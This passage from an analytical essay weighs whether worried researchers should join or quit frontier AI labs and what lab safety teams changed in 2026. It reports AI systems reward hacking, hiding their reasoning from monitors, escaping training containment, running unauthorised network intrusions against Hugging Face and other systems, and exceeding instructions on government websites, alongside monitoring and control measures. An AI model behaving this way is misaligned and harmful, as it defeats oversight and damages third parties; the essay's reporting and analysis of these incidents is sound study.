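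He doesn't apply this argument to Anthropic, where many staff would try to put reasonable safety measures in place without one more recruit. That difference could change the formula's result. In the earlier example, the safety researcher's work removes 10 units of risk, and the company would fill the post anyway with probability 0.9. At a careless company, q, the share of that work a replacement would do, might be 0.2, because the post would probably go to someone less worried. The net effect is then 10 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.2) − 0.6 − 1, or +6.6. At a careful company, q might be 0.95. With the other numbers unchanged, the net effect is then −0.15, so the safer company would be the worse choice.

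That comparison assumes the work is equally useful at both companies, which several readers of the essay disputed. One critic with experience at Google thought that ten people among a thousand researchers, or 1% of the staff, would get closer to 0.3% of the computing power than 3%, because managers would value their work less than other teams' work. The critic thought it mattered more that almost every useful safety measure disturbs other people's work, with the possible exception of monitoring the company's own use of its models after the fact. Others feared that a careless company would keep the ten away from its riskiest projects, or decide that worried people cause trouble and stop hiring them.

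Outsiders could check parts of this dispute against a company's records, which would show how much computing power its safety staff receive, how many of their proposals it adopts and how many of those it later reverses. The records would also show whether ten ordinary safety researchers do as well as ten chosen for their political skill, a difference both sides thought important.

Shlegeris has an interest in the answer. He published the essay on the blog of Redwood Research, which develops cheap methods for controlling models that may be untrustworthy, and the essay recommends more research of that kind. If the ten people could achieve nothing, fewer companies would have a use for Redwood's methods. But he may well have chosen the research because he already believed the argument.

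Some people hope to stay at an AI company so that they can sound the alarm at the crucial moment. Junior staff may never see the evidence that would justify an alarm, because companies restrict sensitive projects to people they trust. Whistleblowers who keep their jobs may also lose access to such projects, which gives them a reason to wait for better evidence before speaking out. If danger grows gradually, without a single shocking event, the right moment may never seem to come. A researcher could partly guard against this by writing down in advance which test results or decisions would justify speaking out, and giving a dated copy to someone outside the company.

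People who plan to influence their colleagues should expect their colleagues to influence them. Any influence one employee exerts within a company is received by another, so the average employee can't influence colleagues more than colleagues influence him or her. 80,000 Hours, whose advisers warned about such influence, recommends keeping friends and savings outside the company and being ready to quit.

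### What a respected name does for the company

In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, who had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the written principles behind it. His case is useful for thinking about L, the harm from the legitimacy a person lends the company, because he was already well known for detailed reports on how AI systems might seek power or deceive the people training them. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls that his old team wanted thoughtful readers to be able to follow its reasoning and say where it had gone wrong, even if they didn't trust its staff or advisers.

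Readers can still judge those reports on their arguments, wherever Carlsmith works now, but they can't do that with what he learns from confidential work at Anthropic. He wrote that he was speaking only for himself, but also that he had shown the essay to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it. That is an ordinary courtesy to an employer, and there is no sign that either organisation asked for changes. Still, the company saw the text first, which matters to anyone using the essay to judge how frankly an insider can write about a company.

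Opponents of joining argue that safety teams lend companies legitimacy, whoever is on them. In their view, most safety work at the labs either makes models easier to sell or gives the company an excuse to continue, and leaves the hardest problems of alignment unsolved. This is a charge of safetywashing, which means presenting work as safety progress when it mainly improves the company's capabilities or reputation. If this charge is right, even a sincere and talented safety researcher can increase risk, because better work gives the company more legitimacy.

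Some of the best engineers worry about AI, and a respected safety team may persuade them to take jobs that speed up AI development. A company that only wanted a good name could get one for less money, since most customers have never heard of alignment research and would probably be more impressed by a donation to schools. To find out how often safety teams draw in worried engineers, researchers could ask engineers before they accept offers why they prefer one lab to another, and see whether fewer accept after a well-known safety researcher has left.

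The people who make this charge have interests too. Some work for organisations that campaign to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Those organisations would find it harder to raise money if donors believed that the labs' safety teams had the problem under control. That doesn't justify dismissing the charge, any more than Shlegeris's job justifies dismissing his argument.

### Stopping unilaterally and raising awareness

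By the start of November 2026, after Coxon's resignation, the argument had moved from whether worried people should join the labs to whether those already there should leave. Scott Alexander, who had defended the sincerity of the companies' warnings in October, criticised a strategy he called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition, under which companies that take alignment seriously must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. SURA also holds that employees who take alignment seriously should quit, whether they work on capabilities or alignment and regardless of how their company compares with its rivals, and that countries should restrict AI without waiting for others.

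Alexander prefers a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he thinks it probably won't happen. Under his Plan C, for a world without a pause, the more careful companies would stay ahead of the others and, as AI became really dangerous, agree among themselves to stop making it more capable. They would use their lead to work on safety, then release their system just before less careful companies caught up. If worried people resign from the careful companies now, fewer of them will be there to carry out the plan.

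The argument depends on whether mass resignations would raise the chance of a global pause by enough to outweigh the harm to Plan C. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a pause has a 20% chance of happening and would certainly prevent a catastrophe, and that Plan C has a 40% chance of success if there is no pause. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 52%. If resignations raised the chance of a pause to 25% but reduced Plan C's chance of success to 30%, the total would fall to 47.5%. If they reduced Plan C's chance only to 36%, the total would still be 52%, and with any smaller reduction the resignations would make the world safer.

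Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's best point is that much of the hope may lie in Plan C. He mainly disagrees with Alexander about how much resignations would damage that plan. He accepts that extreme forms of SURA could damage it but expects reasonable forms to help even Plan C, though he admits that the direction of the effect is unclear. He also doubts that supporters of SURA need all the premises Alexander attributes to them.

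| Premise that Alexander attributes to SURA | Mowshowitz's answer | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is very unlikely to succeed, at least under Plan C | Uncertain, but those who believe it have good arguments | Factual, though hard to check beforehand |
| Racing to superintelligence is wrong in itself | Agrees, although he doesn't normally judge acts by rules | Moral |
| Racing uses up valuable time | Agrees | Factual, and partly checkable |
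| Resignations raise awareness and help to bring about a pause | Thinks this is obvious | Factual and checkable |

Alexander and Mowshowitz would both lose public standing if the danger of AI turned out to be imaginary. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, a forecast of superintelligent AI from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, and Mowshowitz writes a newsletter largely about AI and its dangers. Because they share this reputational interest, it doesn't explain why they disagree about quitting.

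Nicholas Decker took Alexander's side. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, Decker (2026) argues that companies can afford costly precautions only if they are ahead of their competitors, so a pause by the leaders would let companies that take more risks catch up. Mechanize, an AI company that was recruiting software engineers, sponsored the post, and Decker promised that his views were entirely independent of the sponsorship. His economic argument doesn't depend on that promise, but his claim that AI has no realistic path to killing everyone for at least three years depends more on his judgement, and it is convenient for a company that hires people to work on AI.

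Plan C fails if the careful companies have no lead to use for safety work. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the pseudonymous writer CA23 argues that Anthropic is on course to have less than a month's lead when it needs one. A month would give even a large safety team little time to solve a problem that researchers have worked on for years. CA23 also lists points in Anthropic's favour, including that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that commercial success helps it influence policy. Outsiders can estimate the lead among released models by comparing when companies reach the same test scores. But the lead that matters is among unreleased models, and only insiders or evaluators with deep access could measure it.

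Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, thought that Alexander had argued against too weak a version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one company stop its capabilities research and announce this. The company would move the staff to alignment and to products based on existing models instead of dismissing them, and it would resume training if no other company stopped. This would avoid much of the damage to Plan C, because the company would keep its worried employees and lose only a limited amount of time.

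Alexander might reply that a company could more easily promise to pause on the condition that its rivals did too, and would lose nothing if they refused. Irving denies that such a promise is always easier to obtain. The company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had paused, and companies are not used to acting on such evidence. A company pausing alone can define the pause to suit its teams and start immediately. This could still be costly if investors or customers moved to a competitor in the meantime, so a short trial by one company would be informative whether Alexander or Irving is right.

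### Do public resignations work?

The safety researcher in the earlier example reduced risk by 1.2 units by taking the job. The formula leaves out how much a public resignation might reduce risk by serving as a warning. Suppose that one resignation in 20 becomes a major news story that reduces risk by 50 units, and the rest have no effect. The average resignation is then worth 2.5 units, and the researcher should quit. If only one in 50 becomes a major story, the average is one unit, and the researcher should stay. By this reasoning, Coxon's decision was easier, because he trained models and had little safety work to give up.

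Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, suggests that timing explains much of Coxon's impact. People had warned about AI risk for years without attracting much attention beyond their own circles. By September 2026 the Hugging Face attack and a series of AI breakthroughs had made the public more receptive. Another researcher quitting over safety looked fairly minor, and Coxon had no idea what would follow. If Lambert is right, the next person to resign can't count on a similar response. News outlets may lose interest as resignations accumulate, or they may treat a series of them as a much bigger story.

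To judge whether resignations work, researchers would need a list of all of them, including those that hardly anyone noticed. They could then record how much coverage each received and whether the company or any lawmaker did anything they had not already planned. Coxon's resignation clearly reached the public and drew frank statements from colleagues such as Hubinger. Whether it changed what any company did is less clear. Amodei called for a slowdown within days, but he gave the Hugging Face attack as one of his reasons.

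Resignations could do the most harm to safety when only a small share of staff resign. Suppose 200 of a company's 2,000 researchers are worried about catastrophe, and all leave. If the company fills 180 of the posts with people who aren't worried, it has lost only 1% of its researchers but everyone who might have objected to a dangerous release. Mass resignations slow a company down only if it can't find replacements. Current employees can also do things that former ones can't. The July letter *Pacing the Frontier* attracted attention partly because more than a thousand people who worked at frontier companies had signed it.

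Many people who leave for safety reasons do so quietly. In the discussion below *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris described the people he had talked to who thought their company was too careless. He said most of them had left because they found it unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere, and most had not directly criticised the company afterwards. Another participant objected that about six people had used their departure from OpenAI to criticise its attitude to risk. One of the people being discussed replied that distrust of OpenAI's leaders was a significant reason they had left, but bad safety policies were not.

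If Alexander is right about Plan C, leaving silently is the worst choice for a safety researcher whose new job isn't much better, because the company loses the researcher's work and nobody hears a warning. Shlegeris usually advises against leaving a company with very few safety staff, though he says it depends on the person's skills.

Alexander also believes that SURA would reduce the chance of a global pause. Some people who share his concern about AI fear that an alarmed public would demand badly designed laws. But Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that involving the public is not very dangerous, and that regulating AI too little would be far worse than regulating it too much. A mistaken law would often just slow development, and she doubts that society would then go an extremely long time without restarting it. Her argument is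 much weaker for anyone who expects AI to save many lives soon or who thinks the risk of catastrophe is tiny. Grace has made a career of studying these risks, but her point about which mistakes can be reversed doesn't depend on her authority.

### Is it wrong whatever the consequences?

Even if everyone agreed on these facts, some would still say that people shouldn't build something that might kill everyone. Mowshowitz thinks that anyone who does so needs a very good reason, which puts the burden of proof on the person who stays. An engineer who thinks the job probably does slightly more good than harm would meet the formula's standard but not Mowshowitz's.

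Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C amounts to openly trying to dominate the world through AI. In both cases, a group decides that it is good and must therefore build a dangerous technology before others do. Buterin says he learned, partly from Alexander's own essays, to act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Plan C fails that test because if every company that thinks itself the most responsible speeds up, the result is a race. In 2021 Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, cryptocurrency that sold for hundreds of millions of dollars.

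Alexander replied that he too wants a mutual agreement first, and that the important question is what to do if it fails. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him at length. Alexander would prefer a world without nuclear weapons, but doesn't think a country should give up all of its own while its enemies keep theirs. He considers war evil, but wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. In American politics, he supports the party he considers the lesser evil. He argues that in each case, if only the better side refused to take part, it would help the worse side win.

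Ben Pace, who has long helped run LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of this exchange, thinks these comparisons leave out the main danger. In one of his own, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government. Some citizens raise a militia to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, after stopping the cartels, should reward the militia or arrest its members too. In another comparison, a safety company starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than a competitor's, and an employee must decide whether to stay.

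The two sets of analogies assume different facts. Alexander's example understates the harm that the better side could do by winning, because a Ukrainian victory wouldn't endanger Ukraine the way a careful company's own AI might endanger everyone. Pace's example makes the choice look easier than it is, because the Mexican government has the power to stop both groups and no AI company employee does. His example of a doomsday company is closer to the employee's position, but it assumes that the better company's device is as deadly as its rival's, which Alexander would dispute.

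This moral argument therefore depends partly on how much safer the careful company's AI would be. If careful and careless companies had the same 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, Plan C would have no benefit to offset the harm of racing. If the chances were 5% for a careful company and 50% for a careless one, refusing to take part could leave the world in much greater danger, and someone who still refused would be following a rule despite that danger. Evidence about AI cannot settle whether they would be right to refuse.

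A rule against building dangerous things also has to specify how much risk is too much. Few people would help to build a machine with a 10% chance of killing everyone, but a rule against any chance would forbid much ordinary science. 80,000 Hours doesn't accept that harmful work is excusable because someone else would otherwise do it, but calls it "too extreme and dogmatic" to rule out every act that may cause harm as part of a plan to do more good.

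It is also unclear who such a rule covers. Alexander defines SURA as requiring alignment researchers to quit along with the people who train the models. But someone who refuses to design an unsafe bridge might willingly inspect one, and a researcher who tests models for dangerous behaviour could claim to be doing a similar job. The claim is convincing if a bad result can delay a release. If the company releases the model whatever the tests find, the researcher's work mainly helps the company look careful.

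## What safety teams have changed inside AI companies

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work because models had misbehaved or had become too capable for the security around them. So a bad result could delay a model at these companies, at least sometimes. It is harder to tell how much safety staff contributed to the delays, because the companies have described what they stopped and for how long but seldom name the people who found the problem or argued for stopping.

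### Pauses and delays in 2026

The earliest case, a small one, came in February, when Anthropic was training its model Mythos Preview by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. Staff saw signs of reward hacking, which means collecting the reward without doing the task. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer, and adding many caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and restarted from a point before the model had learned these habits, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

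In April, the company paused all changes to its training environments for about a month. These environments are the simulated tasks and scoring rules that a model learns from. The company had been producing them faster than it could check them. It had also found that some training runs were accidentally rewarding or punishing the model's written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide what it is doing. Staff flagged over 10% of the environments in use and returned them to use only after repairs.

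Anthropic gives the clearest credit to its security team, which in early April directed a company-wide effort that took priority over research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

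OpenAI paused some model development after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's conclusion about Astra to internal evaluations and expert assessments, and says it paused any Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold at that time.

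| Company and date | What it stopped | For how long | Stated reason | Credit to safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | A training run, rolled back | Three days of training lost | Reward hacking | Fairly firm, though Anthropic names no team |
| Anthropic, April | Changes to training environments | About a month | Faulty environments | Fairly firm |
| Anthropic, April | Most new product features | Until teams met security criteria | Growing exposure to attack | Firm: the security team led the effort |
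| OpenAI, July to August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks | Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities | Weak: an outside incident came first |
| Anthropic, July to August | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Its models' break-ins to real systems | Weak: an outside incident came first |
| OpenAI, August | Astra work below the new security standard | Until each project complied | Internal evaluations | Partial |
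| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | About six days | A model's escape onto the internet | Unclear |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of safety | Unclear: Anthropic cites no finding |

Anthropic's summer pause shows how one company's disclosure can lead to another's. Anthropic looked for break-ins by its own models only after OpenAI reported that its models had escaped a sealed test environment, and it found three incidents. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, noted that Anthropic had earlier argued it would not immediately need to pause as long as it followed its own safety rules.

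OpenAI's September pause is the hardest to interpret. According to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), the company announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had acted beyond their instructions on federal government websites. But OpenAI's incident report tied the pause to a different event, in which an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* dates that escape to 20 September, while a Reuters report, KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, dates it to 2 September. Depending on which date is right, OpenAI took either about five days or more than three weeks to stop training. It resumed training on 1 October, without internet access.

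OpenAI also held back a finished model that month. It said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

### Other reasons to pause

Companies may have had several motives for these decisions besides their safety staff's advice. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new caution followed resignations, viral warnings from former researchers and disclosures about escaping agents. OpenAI was also short of computing power and had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A company in that position may lose less by pausing training, because it can use some of the chips to serve customers instead. By late August, OpenAI also faced a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general over the Hugging Face attack.

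A commercial motive can explain Anthropic's February rollback, but publicity and legal trouble can't, because nobody outside the company knew about the reward hacking. A model that games its rewards is a worse product, so even a company with no safety staff would have reason to fix a training task that teaches cheating. Crediting safety staff with the rollback would require knowing that the engineers in charge of the run would otherwise have missed the problem or ignored it.

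The November delay was the longest, and Anthropic has said the least about what led to it. Amodei wrote that the company had put off pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, from November to January to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He argued that a six-week delay was "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Ortutay (2026) reported the news in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, eleven days after the company's stock market debut, which raised $81 billion.

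Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier Claude model to January and moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (the running of trained models) to alignment and other projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The staff moves are more convincing than the delay because they take people away from work the company wanted done, whereas a delay is easy to announce and hard to tell from an ordinary slip in the schedule. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) made the same point, calling the announcement more than a delay.

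Six weeks is long enough to close particular security gaps, which is one of the purposes Amodei gave for the delay. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes for Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an agreement with China. If so, the delay removes little of the total risk, even if it is sincere.

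### Warnings that changed nothing

OpenAI staff noticed the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack weeks before it happened. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a software repository as an improvised message board, and saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In July the agents broke into Hugging Face and ran their own code on 41 of its servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

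The safety team in this case did its job, but the risk stayed the same because nobody acted on what the team found. Judged by the number of faults it found, the team would have counted as a success. OpenAI admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The admission is more credible because it hurts the company, although outside investigators were already at work when OpenAI published it.

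OpenAI has since changed how it responds to alarms. If its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June the on-call staff let the evaluation run because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule they would have needed a good reason to let it continue. This could matter more than hiring extra reviewers, because staff are now expected to pause when in doubt. But OpenAI adopted the rule after a public disaster, so it is hard to credit the change to the people who had spotted the problem in May.

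Anthropic found a similar weakness. In some cases its automated monitors flagged a faulty training environment, but human reviewers dismissed the flag as a false alarm, so the environment stayed in use longer than it should have. Anthropic doesn't say who the reviewers were or whether they were under pressure to keep training on schedule. The experiments on auditors found bias in unclear cases like these, where one answer was convenient, but tired reviewers with too many flags would make the same mistakes.

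The tests that companies run before release have also missed problems. After investigating its models' break-ins, Anthropic said that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model can't solve without breaking the rules.

### Safeguards in use and methods that spread

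Safety staff can most firmly claim to have changed a company when it puts a method they published into its products. In early 2025 Anthropic researchers published a defence called constitutional classifiers, which are separate models that screen users' questions and the main model's answers. In the company's tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to extract forbidden answers from 86% to 4.4%. In May that year Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers of this kind, to stop people using it to make biological or chemical weapons.

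Even in this case, employees don't deserve all the credit. Government testers in the United States and Britain attacked Anthropic's safeguards and reported the weaknesses they found, and Anthropic says their work "materially improved the security of our systems". A fall in successful attacks in a test also doesn't show how many people would have tried to make a weapon, or how many would have succeeded.

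Some safety practices spread from one lab to another. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and a similar one at Google DeepMind followed Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy within eight months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. Rival recruiters could confirm or deny this, but so far the only evidence is Amodei's word, and his strategy depends on the claim. Governments were also pressing companies for policies like Anthropic's at the time, and 16 companies promised to write them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

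A rule against punishing models for what they write in their reasoning has also spread. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that if training punishes a model for writing down its plan to cheat, the model may keep cheating and stop writing it down. Anthropic tries to avoid such training for the same reason, and in April 2026 it added technical barriers against doing it by accident. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI later dismissed, led a 2025 position paper on the subject by researchers from several labs. By August OpenAI required monitors that read this reasoning, among other signals, for all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools on its stronger models.

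OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may have outlasted the team that ran it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. In early August the company applied the framework's definition of "Critical" to Astra and restricted work on it. If the newspaper was right, staff who wrote the rule in 2023 affected a decision made after their team had gone, and a yearly review of each team's achievements would not credit them for it.

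### Superalignment and the missing computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. The team had four years to find out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

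When Leike left, he wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. The team still produced research, including a study of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one.

There is good evidence that OpenAI did not deliver the computing power it had promised, but the reason is unclear. The company's leaders may have preferred products to safety, as Leike believed. The team had also lost Sutskever's protection, because he had voted to remove Altman in November 2023 and had little influence after Altman returned. OpenAI never said publicly when it would hand over the computing power, so it could have meant to do so towards the end of the four years. Its total supply was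 also growing, and if it tripled, 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 7% of the new total. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups, but only its internal records of who used which chips could show whether it did.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models in 2026 took about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models themselves used. This figure measures something different from the share of computing power OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team, so it does not mean the company has kept that promise. Superalignment had to ask for computing power from people who wanted it for other work, whereas monitoring is a condition of running the model, so a manager who wants the run must also provide computing power for the monitoring.

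### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready for them, whatever its competitors did. It removed that promise in February 2026. Under the new version, it would consider a delay if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving its safeguards.

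One of Anthropic's reasons was that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead", as Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME. The company also said that it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that no company could put the strongest security measures in place alone.

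Critics thought Anthropic had kept its promise to pause only while doing so cost it nothing. The company had just raised $30 billion, and a pause would have become expensive at about the time it might have become necessary. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Some critics had argued long before that the policy did not strictly require a pause, since the company could redefine its thresholds. If they were right, the February change was smaller than it appeared from the headlines.

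People who work on safety policy at Anthropic helped write the new version and defended it in public, so the change was not simply a defeat for safety staff. They may have been right that a promise nobody expected the company to keep was worth less than reports it would publish. But they also held equity in a company that the old promise could have stopped, and outsiders can't tell whether the argument for the new version or their equity influenced them more.

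Anthropic then slowed parts of its work in April, July and November without being required to. These pauses don't show that the old promise was unnecessary, because the company chose how long each one lasted and could tolerate the delay. The promise was meant for a case in which the company's leaders had to stop against their wishes, perhaps for a year, with a competitor about to overtake them. No lab has yet publicly faced such a case.

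### The letter that brought back Altman

OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 that they could overrule the board. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and reinstated him. Sutskever signed it three days after voting for the dismissal. Altman returned within a week, under a largely new board.

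Employees had been about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. It went ahead a few months after he returned. The sale is the obvious reason to suspect that money influenced the letter, but other explanations are at least as plausible. The board gave almost no explanation for the dismissal, so employees had little reason to take its side. Many feared that the company would collapse and end a project they believed in. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, later said that staff had heard the company would be destroyed unless he came back, and that some were afraid to oppose him. Toner has an interest in this account because it explains why so few employees supported the board.

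If equity drove employees to sign the letter, those with the most to sell should have been more likely to sign than recent recruits with nothing vested. But more than nine in ten employees signed, so there is little difference between the groups to find, even with the company's payroll records. This makes it hard to tell from the signatures whether employees acted out of financial interest, loyalty or fear.

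According to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. That is about a tenth of the company's 2025 staff, and the letter did not threaten a walkout. The 2023 letter worked within days because its signatories could have closed the company by carrying out their threat to leave. Safety staff alone have never had that power. They would need capabilities staff to join them in a cause that would probably lower the value of everyone's shares instead of rescuing it, as the 2023 letter did.

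### Did safety research speed up commercial AI?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began largely as safety research. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, Leike and Amodei, published an influential version in 2017. Five years later, OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT.

In OpenAI's own tests in 2022, raters preferred the answers of a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback to those of GPT-3, although GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger.

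Christiano defended research on training models with human feedback in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He accepted that it had sped up AI but thought the effect was modest, because companies could get much of the same benefit by training models on examples of good answers, and would have developed feedback training before long anyway. He argued that without it, people would have underestimated the models for longer, and progress would then have been more sudden. He also thought researchers had to solve this simple problem before they could study harder ones, such as how to judge a model's work on tasks that people can't check.

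Others replied that what mattered was ChatGPT's popularity, which brought a lot of money into AI and pushed Google to rush out a competitor. A slightly worse product, or one released a year later, might not have done that. The disagreement is partly about what feedback training should be compared with. It was an enormous improvement on raw GPT-3 but a smaller one on a model trained with good examples, and nobody knows how many people would have used a chatbot trained only on examples. Christiano had an interest in the answer because he helped invent the method, but the comparison between models doesn't rely on his testimony.

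Later research has made the safety benefit less clear. Models trained on people's ratings learn to flatter people, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because it had become too eager to please. Companies now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning with automatic scoring, such as checking whether a program runs, which carries its own risks. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models could cheat. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other computers and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Safety researchers aren't to blame for all reinforcement learning, which is much older than their work on language models. But they helped establish it as a way to train these models, and many of their successors now work on the problems it causes.

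### When a safety score measures something else

A team may also appear to have made a model safer when the model has only become more capable. Richard Ren and colleagues, mostly at the Center for AI Safety, examined this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They gave dozens of models standard tests of knowledge and reasoning and combined each model's results into a single capability score. Then they checked how closely the models' scores on well-known safety benchmarks correlated with their capability scores.

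Scores on many safety tests closely tracked models' general capability. The correlation was about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match, for a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods and another of whether they recognise ordinary moral judgements. More capable models did worse on other tests, for example because they contained more knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. Some of the researchers who reported these results had helped create the moral-judgement test, so they were criticising their own work.

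Suppose a company's old model scored 60 on a safety test and its new one scores 75. If other companies' equally capable models average 74, the safety team can take credit for about one of the 15 points. The new model may be safer in the way the test measures, since a model that knows more will repeat fewer falsehoods. But the company would have got most of the improvement without a safety team, so calling it safety progress would be safetywashing.

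In later models, other kinds of safety have not improved automatically with capability. Korbak and colleagues say in their letter that Korbak had worked on finding out why the written reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor than earlier models' reasoning. A team that only kept the reasoning from becoming even harder to monitor would deserve credit, even though its score would not have changed.

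### The company without its safety staff

We know about all these cases because a company described them, an employee talked or an attack became public. A company can keep quiet about a warning it ignored, and may do the same with one it acted on if the story would embarrass it. The published cases could therefore make safety teams look either more or less effective than they are.

Harms that a safety team prevents leave little evidence. Anthropic suspects that its checks on training environments "may have prevented more severe alignment incidents", and it tried to find out through its experiment with the 80 faulty environments. The model that learned to cheat in them behaved much worse in simulations than it had before that training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. This is the closest anyone has come to testing what happens without the safeguards, and it is good evidence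 that faulty environments are dangerous.

The experiment doesn't show that safety staff prevented that danger. Anthropic chose only environments it knew to be faulty, whereas a company with no safety staff would have trained on a mixture of good and bad ones, and such a company's engineers would have repaired some of the bad ones for commercial reasons. The experiment also compares two models, when we would need to compare two companies that differ only in whether they have safety staff, and no such pair exists. OpenAI and Anthropic differ in their leaders, customers, models and luck as well.

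Safety and security staff have found serious faults, built safeguards that companies now use, and contributed to delays of days to weeks. They have not been able to make a company deliver the computing power it promised, and OpenAI overrode one of its clearest internal warnings and changed course only after the damage was public.

An individual reviewer can't claim a proportional share of even the team's successes. Suppose ten reviewers each have a 30% chance of spotting a given fault, independently of one another. Together they would catch about 97% of faults, and nine of them would catch about 96%. The tenth reviewer would spot about 30 of every hundred faults, but the team would miss only about one more without them. A reviewer who is the only one able to spot a certain kind of fault has a far greater effect, and the team's total wouldn't show that either.

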